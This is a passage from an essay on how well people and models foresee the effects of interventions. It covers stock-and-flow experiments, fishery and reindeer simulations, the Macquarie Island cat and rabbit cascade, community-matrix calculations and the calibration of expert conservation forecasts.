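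Cronin and Sterman's team tried to make the problem easier by cutting the number of data points, replacing the graph with a table, and replacing the store with a bathtub. None of these changes made a reliable difference. In another version, undergraduates could leave an hour-long session as soon as they had answered everything correctly. Only 16% identified the minute with the highest total on their first try. The experimenter told them which answers were wrong, but those who eventually solved both problems needed 4.6 attempts on average, and some never did.

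Cronin and colleagues call the underlying mistake the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a total rises and falls along with whatever flows into it. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere keeps rising until emissions drop to the rate at which natural processes remove it, but someone who reasons this way will expect it to fall as soon as emissions do. An overseer could make this mistake even with every relevant number on the screen, so giving people more data is not enough to fix it.

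### Reindeer and fish

Natural resources combine accumulation with delay. The economist Erling Moxnes has studied how people manage them without competitors. This rules out the usual explanation for overuse, which is that each user takes more before the others can. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, he asked people to set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier grazing had badly depleted the lichen that the animals eat. All of them allowed too much grazing.

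Suppose that the lichen grows by 5 tonnes a year and the herd eats 8. Reducing the herd until it eats 6 seems like a large cut, but the lichen keeps shrinking. As it shrinks, it grows more slowly, so next year even a herd that eats 5 will be too large. The manager has to cut the herd well below what seems proportionate and then wait for the pasture to recover.

In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes gave 83 people, most of whom worked in Norway's fisheries sector, exclusive rights to a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. They bought an average of 60% more boat capacity than they needed and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. Because boats last, a manager who keeps buying them until fish become scarce ends up with too many.

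### Practice and better information

Simulators seem likely to help, since they can show people years of outcomes in an afternoon. *Simulation-Based Learning in Higher Education* combined 145 studies and found that simulations improved skills by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for an educational method. But the studies covered complex skills in general, many of which don't involve predicting how a system will respond over a long period.

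Results from simulated markets are less encouraging. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, people repeatedly managed the launch of a new product. Sales could grow quickly through word of mouth, then collapse once most potential customers owned the product. People's average results improved with practice, but strong feedback in the market hurt their results as much after practice as before. The changes in their decisions suggested that they had adjusted their habits without understanding the market any better. Such habits probably won't carry over well to a system that works differently.

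Delay can also interfere with learning. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated learners of varying sophistication and found that all of them learned poorly if they misjudged how long an action took to produce its result, because they credited the wrong action. A practice simulator for overseers should therefore show which earlier decision led to each outcome, which few real workplaces can do.

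Explaining how the system works seems to help more than reporting results. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* describes an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback, meaning information about how the parts of the project affected one another, did best, followed by those who received advice in advance on how to make the decisions. In fisheries, too, knowing how the species grows improves people's management more than a more accurate count of the fish does.

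People can know that a system is complicated and still be unable to manage it. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) reports that participants mentioned the complications when explaining their decisions but could not deal with them, whichever of two formats was used to present the results. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997, found that task complexity usually affected performance, while the evidence on decision aids remained controversial.

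Advice can help people act before damage becomes visible. *Challenges for sustainability* reports that advice from experts who recommended early action counteracted people's tendency to wait and see when managing a resource. It also treats misleading advice as an obstacle to sustainability, and a manager who needs advice may find it hard to tell good advice from misleading advice. In an earlier experiment with an overgrazed reindeer pasture, *Are advice adhered to?* (Moxnes, 2009) found that advice tended to make people's decisions more varied.

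### Letting a model decide

Holden and Ellner (2016), in *Human judgment vs. theoretical models for the management of ecological resources*, compared how well students and several mathematical models managed a simulated herring fishery. After eight simulated years of practice, each student decided how many herring to catch in each of 21 more years. The models then managed the same fishery through the same random good and bad years that each student had experienced.

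The best policy was to leave 2,049 tons of fish in the sea every year and catch the rest, which means catching nothing in a bad enough year. Only 30 students did something like this. Most caught a roughly constant share of the fish, so they kept fishing when the stock was low. The students earned 65.4% of the profit that the best policy would have earned, and only 11% of them earned more than 90% of it.

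Most students did worse than a model that had to estimate the growth of the fish from the practice data, and worse than models that used the wrong growth equation. Even by the end of the game, the estimate of one of the two growth parameters was off by more than 25% in over 40% of cases, but many of these models still made more profitable decisions than the students.

A second game added a delay by making salmon take three years to mature. The best policy was to catch only adults. The students caught more young fish than adults, but their average score fell only slightly, to 63.6% of the best possible profit. Holden and Ellner had matched the growth rates of the two species, so faster growth in salmon can't explain the similar scores. A delay does less harm when one mistake can't destroy the whole system. In this game, three generations of salmon lived side by side without mixing, so a student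 who wiped out one could learn from the mistake and still fish the others.

In the salmon game, a model with the right structure earned 98.4% of the best possible profit. A cruder model that ignored the ages of the fish earned 72.3% and beat about two-thirds of the students. But its failures were worse than theirs, because it recommended catching nearly all the fish and the fishery collapsed. Students in the herring game, by contrast, had been about as likely to catch too few fish as too many.

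The herring model with the correct growth equation also failed mostly by overfishing. This happened when the weather had been erratic and the student had left similar numbers of fish in the sea every year during practice, so the model had little evidence of how the stock would grow at other sizes. An AI that learns from an organization's records could have the same weakness, since those records mostly describe what people have already tried.

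Holden and Ellner recommend wider use of models, with people stepping in when a model proposes something risky. Their experiment supports the wider use of models better than it supports human intervention. The students never saw the models' proposals, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have stopped the disastrous catches or vetoed good ones as well. The comparison also favoured the models somewhat, because the simulated fish followed equations much like the models' own and the goal was a single number.

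More accurate forecasts don't guarantee better decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) uses examples from fisheries to show that a manager who always picks the model with the best forecasting record can end up with fewer fish and lower profits. A model may predict the stock accurately under the current policy but be wrong about what would happen under a better one. The manager then sees each successful forecast as a reason to continue with the current policy. Before relying on a model to approve an action, an overseer needs to know how well the model predicts the effects of changing the policy.

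### Language models as managers

Researchers have recently had language models play the beer game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that these agents can place different orders on different runs even when demand and inventories are identical, which adds to the swings in the supply chain. An overseer who sees only one proposed order would not notice this variation, but could easily check for it by asking the same model several times.

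Other researchers use language models as stand-ins for human players. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) does so because experimenters can control how a model approaches the game, which they can't do with a person. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* had models replay published experiments, including the one on sharing inventory information, to test how closely the models match people. The models reproduced the direction of an effect better than the spread of people's responses. A language model that plays the overseer in a safety experiment may therefore show a narrower range of behavior than real overseers would.

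All three studies put language models in the manager's position, so they don't show whether a human manager would place more sensible orders with a language model's advice.

### Would experts do better?

Most of these experiments used students, who had no experience in the job and little at stake. But the participants in Moxnes's fishing experiment mostly came from the industry, and they still bought far too many boats. Sterman's beer game players included senior executives of a computer company, though he did not report their results separately. Professional training doesn't seem to remove the difficulty people have in reasoning about accumulation. Among people with medical training, neither age nor years of medical education predicted how well they solved stock-and-flow problems.

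Only two of Holden and Ellner's students had experience managing fisheries, and another five were considering it as a career. None of the seven followed the best type of policy, but seven people are too few to support a conclusion about experts.

A stronger reason for doubt is that real managers have better tools and more time than people in a laboratory. A company's computer lists every outstanding order, so its purchasing manager is unlikely to forget them. Sterman accepted this but argued that the problem reappears in markets where the orders belong to many firms. A property developer knows about its own half-finished offices but may not know how many its competitors have started, and all of them can respond to the same shortage. In American production figures from 1947 to 1987, raw materials had larger swings than consumer goods, as in the beer game. This is consistent with his explanation,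 although other causes could produce the same pattern.

Whether expertise helps an overseer may therefore depend on what the overseer can see. An experienced purchasing manager who has a full list of orders should easily catch the shopkeeper's mistake. The same manager would struggle if several AI agents were responding to one shortage and each sent its proposals to a different person.

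## The removal of cats from Macquarie Island

The people who removed the cats from Macquarie Island had far more experience than the students who ran Holden and Ellner's simulated fisheries. The island, 34 kilometres long and 5 wide, lies in the Southern Ocean, 1,500 kilometres south-east of Tasmania. Tasmania's parks service removed the cats to save the island's seabirds. When it killed the last cat in 2000, its staff had been counting rabbits for 26 years and had studied what the cats ate. Within about six years, rabbits had stripped the vegetation from large areas, and removing them, along with the rats and mice, was going to cost more than AU$24 million.

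Nobody can rerun those years with the cats left in place, and ecologists have disagreed about how much of the damage the decision caused.

### Rabbits, a virus and cats

Cats had lived on Macquarie Island since about 1820. They helped wipe out two land birds found nowhere else, and a study in the 1970s estimated that they killed about 60,000 seabirds a year. Sealers released rabbits in the 1870s for fresh meat, and the rabbits ate the tall tussock grass and large-leaved herbs that hold the soil on steep slopes.

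In 1978 the parks service introduced the myxoma virus, which causes a deadly disease in rabbits. Fleas spread the virus, and staff had spent the previous ten years establishing them on the island. *Macquarie Island flora and fauna management* (1988), by Brothers and Copson, two of the service's biologists, reported that the average count in ten monitored areas fell from about 42 rabbits in 1978 to about 5 in 1986. As rabbit numbers fell, the plants began to grow back.

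The virus also had indirect effects, which were larger than the biologists had expected and mostly welcome. Wekas, flightless birds from New Zealand that preyed on the island's petrels, nearly disappeared, probably because cats ate them instead when rabbits became scarce. Skuas, large predatory seabirds that had also fed on rabbits, moved their nests closer to other food and killed fewer petrels. So the managers already knew that changing the number of rabbits affected other species.

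Before the virus, cats were already killing an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year, and the shortage of rabbits it caused reduced the number of cats. Innovations Report's *While the cat's away* therefore oversimplifies when it gives the common account that the cats turned to seabirds once rabbits became scarce. It is unclear whether the virus made things worse for seabirds overall, but too few remained to withstand much hunting.

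The parks service decided in 1983 to eradicate the cats and began serious work in 1985. The dedicated eradication programme began only in 1998, according to the abstract reproduced in *How the feral cats of Australia's sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island were successfully eradicated*, a news item from ACAP, an international agreement to protect albatrosses and petrels. Between 1996 and 2002, staff caught 761 cats and set traps for 216,574 trap nights (one trap night is one trap left out for one night). They spent the last two years of that period checking that no cats remained.

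Rabbit numbers had begun to rise by then. Bradshaw (2004), who returned to the island after a visit in 2002, found signs of a large recent increase and suspected that the loss of the cats had contributed. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, combined rabbit counts with vegetation surveys and satellite images. They estimated that by 2007 the vegetation had changed on nearly 40% of the island, with moderate to severe change on almost 20%. In places, rabbits had turned tall grassland into short lawn or bare ground.

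### What the managers had foreseen

The managers knew that rabbits might increase without cats, but they expected the virus to keep them down. In 1988 Brothers and Copson predicted that petrels and native plants would recover if the service removed the cats and wekas and controlled rabbits indefinitely. They warned that if the work stopped early, the island could have worse problems than before. They also expected rats to spread as the tussock grass returned. They considered another indirect effect in arguing for removing the cats quickly. If petrels came back first, the cats would have more to eat and would multiply.

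Later plans repeated the condition about rabbits. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues report in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the 1991 management plan called for the control or eradication of rabbits, rats and mice once suitable methods existed. The 1996 plan for the cats acknowledged that rabbits might increase and set aside money for the virus. One of Dowding's co-authors worked for the parks service, so the group had some reason to defend the decision, but they cite documents written before the damage occurred.

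Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, replied that the 1996 plan contained a single sentence on the possible increase in rabbits. It dealt mainly with a different indirect effect, the added pressure on surviving seabirds if rabbits were controlled but cats were not. Other documents were based on the assumption that the vegetation would keep recovering.

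Both accounts can be true. The managers foresaw the direction of the effect but not its size, nor that they would run out of virus. The only supplier had no new stock from early 1999 to late 2000. It made a final batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002. Staff used this over smaller and smaller areas until it was gone in 2006.

The supply therefore failed about a year after the dedicated campaign against the cats began. Anyone who had approved the campaign expecting the virus to control the rabbits now had a reason to reconsider. Stopping would have had a drawback too, because the surviving cats would have bred. But Bergstrom and colleagues argue that if the managers had expected the loss of the cats to matter so much, they would have worked harder on other ways of killing rabbits as soon as they learned that production of the virus was ending. They might also have secured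 money for a full programme years earlier.

### Two explanations for the rabbits

Bergstrom and colleagues attributed the increase in rabbits to the removal of the cats. Dowding and colleagues thought it came from some combination of fewer virus releases, plentiful food after twenty years of plant recovery, the loss of the cats, and climate variation.

They had several reasons to doubt that cats had controlled the rabbits. Rabbits had established themselves on an island that already had cats, and had reached very high numbers before 1978 with cats still there. When Bergstrom's team analyzed all the counts from 1974 to 2006, the best predictors of rabbit numbers were rainfall and whether the virus was present. Cats were a significant predictor only when the analysis left the virus out. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the early cats could feed on huge seabird colonies and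 may have had little need to hunt rabbits.

Dowding's team also pointed out how quickly rabbits breed. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, which was most or all of the island's rabbits when numbers were low. But a female produced 19.3 young a breeding season, so 2,000 females would produce almost 40,000. The cats could therefore have eaten thousands of rabbits without reducing the population. They may still have made a difference, since many young rabbits would have died before they could breed.

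The dates make it very hard to separate the effect of the cats from that of the virus:

| | Virus released regularly | No virus, or supplies running out |
|---|---|---|
| Cats present | 1979 to 1998: rabbits fall and stay low | Before 1978: many rabbits |
| Cats absent | 2001 and 2002: rabbits increase | From 2003: many rabbits, declining by 2008 |

The most informative period, when the island had no cats but staff still released the virus regularly, lasted about two years. Even two years is a generous estimate, because Dowding and colleagues say that staff were already releasing the virus over a smaller area by then. The rabbit counts are also uncertain, with published estimates of the late-1970s peak ranging from 130,000 to 300,000.

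Bergstrom's team had originally treated the virus as either present or absent. For their reply, they obtained records of how many rabbits staff had shot each year with air-gun pellets soaked in virus, and reran the analysis for 1991 to 2006. They assumed the virus had almost no effect from 2003, when the last batch had expired. The absence of cats was still associated with significantly more rabbits, about 20,000 more in one set of counts and 40,000 more in another. They described the effect of the virus as small in the first set, while in the second it was not statistically significant.

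The virus looks more important when its effect is put on the same scale as that of the cats' absence. The figure they called small, −0.00034, is the change in the logarithm of rabbit numbers for each rabbit infected, while the figure for the absence of cats is 0.165. Infecting 485 fewer rabbits in a year would raise the population as much as losing all the cats, since 485 × 0.00034 = 0.165. The scale on their chart of annual infections runs to 1,600, so a drop of several hundred is plausible. Their reply is good evidence that the cats mattered, but it doesn't establish that the cats mattered more than the virus.

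There may also be no single correct way to divide the blame. Dowding and colleagues note that infected rabbits go blind and are probably easier for cats to catch. The virus may also have reduced the rabbits enough for cats to keep their numbers down. In either case, the effect of removing the cats depends on whether the virus is still working. In an invented example, an island has 20,000 rabbits with both cats and the virus, 40,000 with only the virus, 60,000 with only cats, and 130,000 with neither. Removing the cats adds 20,000 rabbits if the virus remains and 70,000 if it has gone. One person could correctly blame the cats' removal for 70,000 extra rabbits and another could correctly blame the loss of the virus for 90,000, although the total increase is only 110,000.

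An overseer would draw different lessons from the two explanations. If removing the cats was the main cause, the forecast of its effects was poor. If the virus was the main cause, the forecast may have been reasonable, and the mistake was relying on a single supplier of the virus. Records kept for calibration should therefore include the conditions a forecast assumed as well as the outcome.

### Was it the wrong decision?

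Dowding and colleagues defended the removal of the cats regardless of its effect on rabbits. Grey petrels bred on the island in 2000 for the first time in over 80 years, and other seabirds were returning from the rock stacks offshore. A fair assessment of the removal has to include the birds that cats would have gone on killing. When the service decided to remove the cats, it could not have removed all the pests together, because nobody had a method for eradicating rabbits and rodents from such a large island.

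They also objected to treating the AU$24 million as the price of removing the cats. The service had intended to eradicate the rabbits and rodents anyway, and most of the cost was for buying and spreading poisoned bait, which would have cost about the same if the cats had still been on the island. This seems right, although the damage may have made the work more urgent.

Bergstrom's team agreed that removing the cats from the island had been necessary. The two sides still disagreed about whether managers had planned well enough for the consequences. Neither side described the case as a simple example of a bad intervention, though it is often told that way.

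The effect on albatrosses is harder to defend. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output* (Cleeland, Pardo and colleagues, 2020) followed three species over 20 years and found no reliable sign that cats had regularly hunted nesting albatrosses, so these birds had little to gain from the cats' removal. But they nest on steep slopes, where the rabbits destroyed the vegetation. At the worst point, the estimated chance that an adult would breed in a given year had fallen by 35% in black-browed albatrosses, 50% in grey-headed albatrosses and 26% in light-mantled albatrosses.

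The first two species declined four and a half years after the island-wide peak in rabbit numbers, probably because both nest in the south, where rabbits peaked later than in the north. These are correlations, and heavy rain also harmed the black-browed albatrosses. But if removing the cats was a substantial cause of the increase in rabbits, a programme meant to protect seabirds helped the petrels and harmed the albatrosses.

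### How an indirect effect can reverse the result

Ecologists use a formula to calculate how a lasting change to one species affects all the others. It starts from a community matrix, a table of how much one more unit of each species raises or lowers the growth rate of every species. Giordano and Altafini (2017) explain how to use the formula in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*.

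At equilibrium, every population has a growth rate of zero. An intervention changes some growth rates by an amount p, and populations then shift by some amount Δx until growth is zero again. If J is the community matrix, the shift in populations changes the growth rates by JΔx. The two changes must cancel out:

JΔx + p = 0, so Δx = −J⁻¹p

The shift in equilibrium is the negative inverse of the community matrix J, multiplied by the change in growth rates. J contains only direct effects, but its inverse also includes indirect ones, because each population adjusts to the changes in all the others.

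A small example with three species shows how this works. The numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Growth rate affected | One more unit of cats | One more unit of rabbits | One more unit of seabirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rabbits | −a | −1 | 0 |
| Seabirds | −b | −c | −1 |

Each −1 means a population slows its own growth as it gets larger. Cats eat rabbits (a) and seabirds (b), and rabbits damage the places where seabirds nest (c). The first row leaves out the benefit cats get from their prey, which doesn't matter if hunters keep cat numbers down regardless.

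Hunting lowers the growth rate of the cats by 1, and solving the rows in order gives the new equilibrium:

- Cats change by −1.
- Rabbits change by +a.
- Seabirds change by b − c·a.

Removing the cats adds b seabirds because fewer are eaten, and subtracts c·a because there are more rabbits, where a is the increase in rabbits and c is the loss of seabirds per unit of that increase. Let a = 1 and b = 0.5. If c is 0.3, seabirds increase by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If c is 0.8, they decrease by 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An overseer could be certain that cats eat both seabirds and rabbits, and that rabbits damage nests, and still not know whether to approve the removal, because the result depends on the sizes of these effects.

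The result also depends on a and b. With c at 0.3, removing the cats helps the seabirds if a is 1. If the loss of a virus doubled the rabbits' response, so that a was 2, the effect on seabirds would be 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The Macquarie albatrosses resemble a species for which b is close to zero, so any increase in rabbits harms them, however small c is.

The formula applies only to small changes near a stable equilibrium. Removing every cat was a large change, and the island's plants were still recovering from a century of grazing at the time. The formula also gives only the final result, not how long it takes, so an overseer can't use it to predict when the first signs of trouble will appear.

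### How often the sign is unknown

How often ecologists can't determine whether an effect is positive or negative depends on the food web. Giordano and Altafini prove that if every loop in the web is positive, the signs of the direct effects determine the signs of all the others. Plants and their pollinators form a positive loop, since more of either means more of the other. A predator and its prey form a negative loop, because more prey means more predators, which means less prey. One such pair is enough to remove the guarantee, and food webs contain many.

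Some effects in a food web may still have a definite sign. In the example above, rabbits always increase when cats are removed, and only the effect on seabirds is in doubt. Giordano and Altafini offer a test that can identify effects with a definite sign when ecologists know a range for each direct effect. It calculates the result for every combination of the highest and lowest values. The number of combinations doubles with each uncertain direct effect, so a web with 20 uncertain direct effects needs about a million calculations.

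Ecologists can also use qualitative models, which need only the signs of the direct effects. Cosme, Thomas and Gaucherel (2023), in *On the History of Ecosystem Dynamical Modeling*, describe ambiguous signs as a well-known and useful property of these models, because they show which measurements would resolve the ambiguity. In the example, an ecologist who wants to know whether removing cats will help seabirds should measure how much harm rabbits do to nests, which would help more than counting the cats more accurately.

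Where nobody can take those measurements, researchers can draw the strengths of the effects at random many times and see how often each result occurs. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8 in the example, 40% of the models predict more seabirds, but if the range is 0 to 0.8, 62.5% do. Such a percentage describes the models the researchers chose, and an overseer shouldn't treat it as the probability of success unless someone has compared similar percentages with real outcomes.

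### Removing the rabbits, rats and mice

Raymond, McInnes and colleagues, including Bergstrom, used this approach to examine the programme that followed in *Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island* (2011). In the combined results of many possible models, native species generally still suffered when only one or two of the three remaining pests were removed, while removing all three led to the recovery of tall tussock grass and seabirds.

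The models supported a plan that managers had already chosen. Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service's *Plan for the Eradication of Rabbits and Rodents on Subantarctic Macquarie Island* (2007) proposed removing rabbits, rats and mice together, mainly because the same poison killed all three and a single operation would be cheaper. *Ecological Restoration of Sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island* dates the funding to 2007 and the first baiting attempt to 2010. The modelling may have given the managers more confidence, but there is no evidence that it changed their choice of targets.

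The modelling was perhaps more useful for its warnings. Raymond's team thought that the attempt to eradicate mice might fail, and that redpolls and starlings, which are not native to the island, might multiply once the other pests had gone. The mouse eradication succeeded, so an overseer who had refused the plan because of the warning would have given up a large benefit. The warning was not wrong, though, since the models only showed that failure was possible. Buckley, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information*, have since developed a probabilistic version of qualitative modelling for other eradications where little is known about how species interact.

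The most serious problem was a direct effect of the poison. Bad weather and shipping delays stopped the baiting in 2010, but the small amount of poison already spread had killed seabirds. The 2007 plan had warned that poison would probably kill other animals, yet so many died that the managers changed their methods. According to PestSmart, an Australian information service on pest animals, the managers had ruled out a second rabbit virus because the island was too cold and wet. They reconsidered and released it in February 2011 to kill as many rabbits as possible before the next round of baiting.

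The interrupted baiting worked as an accidental trial, because dead birds appeared soon enough for the managers to revise the plan before they treated the whole island. The effects of removing the cats had taken years to appear, and by then the managers could not reverse the decision. A deliberate trial on part of the island would probably not have helped with the cats, since cats from the rest of the island would have moved in.

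### The island since the eradication

The parks service declared the island free of rabbits, rats and mice in April 2014. The *Book of Hope case study* by the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub, an Australian conservation research programme, describes the island's ecosystems as recovering rapidly. In Cleeland's study, the albatrosses' estimated chance of breeding also rose again, by 44% in grey-headed albatrosses and by 18% and 20% in the other two species. The damage that alarmed people in 2007 was therefore at least partly reversible, as Dowding and colleagues had expected, but reversing it took another intervention.

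The recovery will affect species differently. Brothers and Copson predicted in 1988 that most of the 19 plant species that benefited from rabbits would decline as the tussock grass returned. The Australian Antarctic Division's *A brave new world as Macquarie Island moves towards recovery* quotes a scientist who also expected some species to do well and others to do badly.

In August 2026 the Australian government decided to withdraw its staff from Macquarie Island in case the H5N1 bird flu virus arrived. More than 80,000 southern elephant seals and millions of breeding seabirds are at risk (The New Daily, *Remote Australian island to be evacuated over bird flu fears*, 2026). On 17 October, tests confirmed the virus in an elephant seal and a kelp gull (The Straits Times, *Australia confirms first H5N1 bird flu case on sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island*, 2026). If seabird numbers fall over the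 next few years, ecologists will find it harder to measure how much the birds gained from removing the cats, rabbits and rodents.

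## Conservation experts' predictions checked against field records

Macquarie Island became well known because its rabbits did so much damage, and a case picked for that reason can't show how often experts' forecasts fail. Measuring that requires recording predictions about ordinary projects and checking them years later. Conservation agencies rely heavily on expert judgement but rarely check it this way.

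### Six species in New South Wales

Saving our Species is a government programme in New South Wales that tries to keep as many threatened species as possible alive in the wild for the next 100 years. *Evaluating a structured expert elicitation approach for adaptive conservation management* (Mayfield, Brazill-Boast and colleagues, 2026) revisited six of the programme's management plans after five years and compared the experts' predictions with monitoring data. The outcomes closely matched the predictions for three species and diverged for the other three.

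The programme's experts used a procedure from *Guidelines for estimating and evaluating species' response to management* (Mayfield, Rhodes and colleagues, 2019). The procedure begins with a process model, a diagram in which arrows marked plus or minus run from causes to effects. In one example, foxes reduce the numbers of both long-nosed potoroos, which are small marsupials, and cats, which also eat potoroos. The diagram shows that killing foxes might help the cats, an indirect effect like those that followed the removal of Macquarie's cats.

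The experts then choose three to five things to monitor, such as the share of a site that potoroos occupy. For each one they give the highest and lowest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. They do this for the present and for 1, 5, 20 and 100 years ahead under four scenarios:

- no management at all
- the management that was in place before the programme
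- the full programme, continuing indefinitely
- the full programme, ending when its current funding does

This comes to 17 sets of four numbers for each thing monitored, or as many as 340 numbers for one species. Most groups in the guidelines' worked examples had one day for the whole exercise, though a group short of time can leave out two of the scenarios.

The scenarios let the experts state how much difference they expect management to make. If they expect potoroos to occupy 60% of a site after five years with fox control and 40% without it, they expect fox control to add 20 percentage points. But monitoring a managed site can only test the 60% figure. If potoroos would have occupied 60% of the site without fox control, the prediction would still count as a close match even though fox control had achieved nothing. Three matches out of six are therefore evidence that experts can predict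 how a managed population will fare, which is easier than predicting the effect of the management.

The sample of six species is also very small. Three matches out of six are consistent with a true rate across the programme anywhere between about 12% and 88%. Most of the study's authors worked for the government department that runs the programme, so they had some interest in finding that the procedure worked, although the three misses don't suggest that they scored the predictions generously.

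Mayfield and colleagues suggest that new threats and unexpected responses to the interventions may explain the failed predictions. A new threat can make a forecast wrong even if the experts understood the intervention. The plan for the scarlet robin, for example, left out wildfire because fires usually occur away from the breeding sites and other programmes manage them. If a fire killed the robins, that would be little evidence about whether the planned work was a good idea. An unexpected response to the work is more worrying for an overseer, who will have approved it on a mistaken belief about what it does. Monitoring similar unmanaged sites would help distinguish the two explanations, since a new threat would probably appear there too.

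### Better guesses, worse margins of error

Researchers can avoid a five-year wait by asking experts to predict existing but unpublished results. In *Evaluating the accuracy and calibration of expert predictions under uncertainty* (2012), McBride, Fidler and Burgman gave experts in four branches of ecology the introduction and methods of forthcoming papers and asked them to predict the findings. Students answered one of the four sets of questions for comparison.

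The experts' best guesses were more accurate than the students' on average, but their calibration was worse. When experts gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer, it did so only 49% to 65% of the time, compared with 76% for the students. For example, if the answer is 45, an expert who guesses 40 with a range of 37 to 43 is much closer than a student who guesses 70 with a range of 30 to 95, but only the student's range contains the answer.

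If the experts' errors follow a bell curve centred on the truth, their ranges would have to be 1.4 to 1.9 times as wide to contain the answer 80% of the time. Suppose an overseer in the earlier model of the optimizer's curse is equally overconfident, and puts the error at 1 when it is really 1.4 to 1.9. The overseer would value a proposal that looks worth 2 at 1, when its expected value is only about 0.4 to 0.7.

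McBride and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between experts' performance and their years of experience, publication record or self-rated expertise, and the best students beat the worst experts. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) likewise found that an expert's standing was a poor guide to performance. An expert's track record on similar questions is a better guide than their standing.

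### Predicting a change in risk

An overseer mainly needs to predict how much an action will change things. McCarthy, Keith and colleagues (2004) tested this ability separately in an online competition, reported in *Comparing predictions of extinction risk using models and subjective judgement*. They wrote detailed computer models of nine invented species, including a snail, a salmon and an owl, and gave entrants ten years of simulated survey data. Entrants could also question a "Sensible Biologist", the person who had created the species.

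The entrants predicted the risk that each population would die out, or shrink by half or by three-quarters, within 10 years and within 50 years. They then predicted the same risks if the species produced 20% fewer young, and if its habitat could support 20% more individuals. Some entrants spent a day or two building population models, while others spent an hour or two and relied on judgement. The organizers ran their own models a thousand times to find the true risks.

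Most entries concerned the four species whose data included no maps. Their average errors, on a scale where 1 is certainty, were as follows:

| | Population models | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk, all predictions | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Level of risk over 10 years | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Level of risk over 50 years | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Change in risk | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The models had a modest advantage over people using judgement at 10 years and almost none at 50. This comparison leaves out three model entries that McCarthy's team expected to be unreliable. All three did badly, so the submitted models as a whole were somewhat worse than the table suggests. The models' clearer advantage was that they tended to be unbiased, while people using judgement usually overestimated the risk. That bias could lead an overseer to approve expensive rescues for species that don't need them.

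Both groups made smaller errors when predicting changes in risk than when predicting levels of risk, but changes are usually smaller than levels, so the smaller errors need not mean greater skill. Among those who used models, accuracy on levels correlated only weakly with accuracy on changes (0.20). An organization that picks overseers for their record in predicting how populations will fare could easily pick people who are mediocre at predicting what an intervention will do.

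Entrants made their largest errors about change when an indirect effect was involved. When the invented small plant produced fewer seeds, its population shrank, the survivors became more inbred, and inbreeding reduced their survival and seed production further. Entrants underestimated the changes in this plant's risk by an average of 0.26 with models and 0.34 with judgement. For the frog, the snail and the small mammal, the average bias was never more than 0.05 in either direction. Modelling helped little with the plant because entrants gave inbreeding too small a role in their models.

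### Birds on replanted farmland

Simulated species can't show whether experts share mistaken beliefs about real ones. In a 2023 study they described in The Conversation, Bennett and colleagues asked eight experienced ornithologists which birds surveyors would find at 20 sites in western Victoria where farmers had planted trees and shrubs. Using a map of each site, its size and age, the number of tree species and details of its management, the ornithologists judged how likely surveyors were to detect each of more than 100 species recorded in the district.

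Eight ornithologists predicted between 15 and 45 bird species at an average site. Surveys by other ornithologists found an average of 19. Some of the eight came close to that number, but all of them predicted a significantly different set of species from the one the surveyors recorded.

The experts also tended to make the same mistakes. They expected too many conspicuous farmland birds, such as galahs and magpie-larks, which range widely and so are often elsewhere during a survey. They expected too few small woodland birds, such as the brown thornbill and the superb fairy-wren. Replanting is meant to bring woodland birds back, so a manager who trusted these predictions might refuse a worthwhile project and never find out that it would have worked.

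Combining the eight sets of predictions gave a better result, though it still differed strongly from the surveys. A simple formula shows why averaging has a limit. If n experts share a bias b, and each also makes an independent error with standard deviation s, then

typical error of the average = √(b² + s²/n)

If experts share a bias of 6 species and have individual errors of 10, one expert's prediction is typically off by 11.7 species. Averaging eight experts' predictions reduces the typical error to 7.0, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 6.1. Adding more experts barely helps once the shared bias accounts for most of the error.

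### Structured elicitation

Structured elicitation is a set of rules for asking experts questions in a way that limits predictable errors. One version, the IDEA protocol, gets its name from the steps Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe how it works:

1. Each expert researches the questions and privately gives a first set of estimates.
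2. The experts see how their answers compare, then discuss their evidence and any differences in how they understood the questions.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The organizer combines the second set mathematically, for example by averaging.

Experts give the two limits before their best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The organizers hold back background data until after the first round so that the experts don't all begin from the same figure. Under the protocol, discussion is not meant to produce agreement, but experts in Saving our Species make individual estimates and then settle on a shared value, which gives a senior or talkative member more influence over the result.

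Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let experts state their own confidence in a range instead of asking for a range at a fixed level of confidence. Across three studies with 79 experts in public health and ecology, ranges adjusted to 80% confidence contained the truth 68% of the time, which was better than earlier studies had found but still overconfident. The ecologists in McBride's study also stated their own confidence and did worse, so changing the wording of the question only partly corrects overconfidence.

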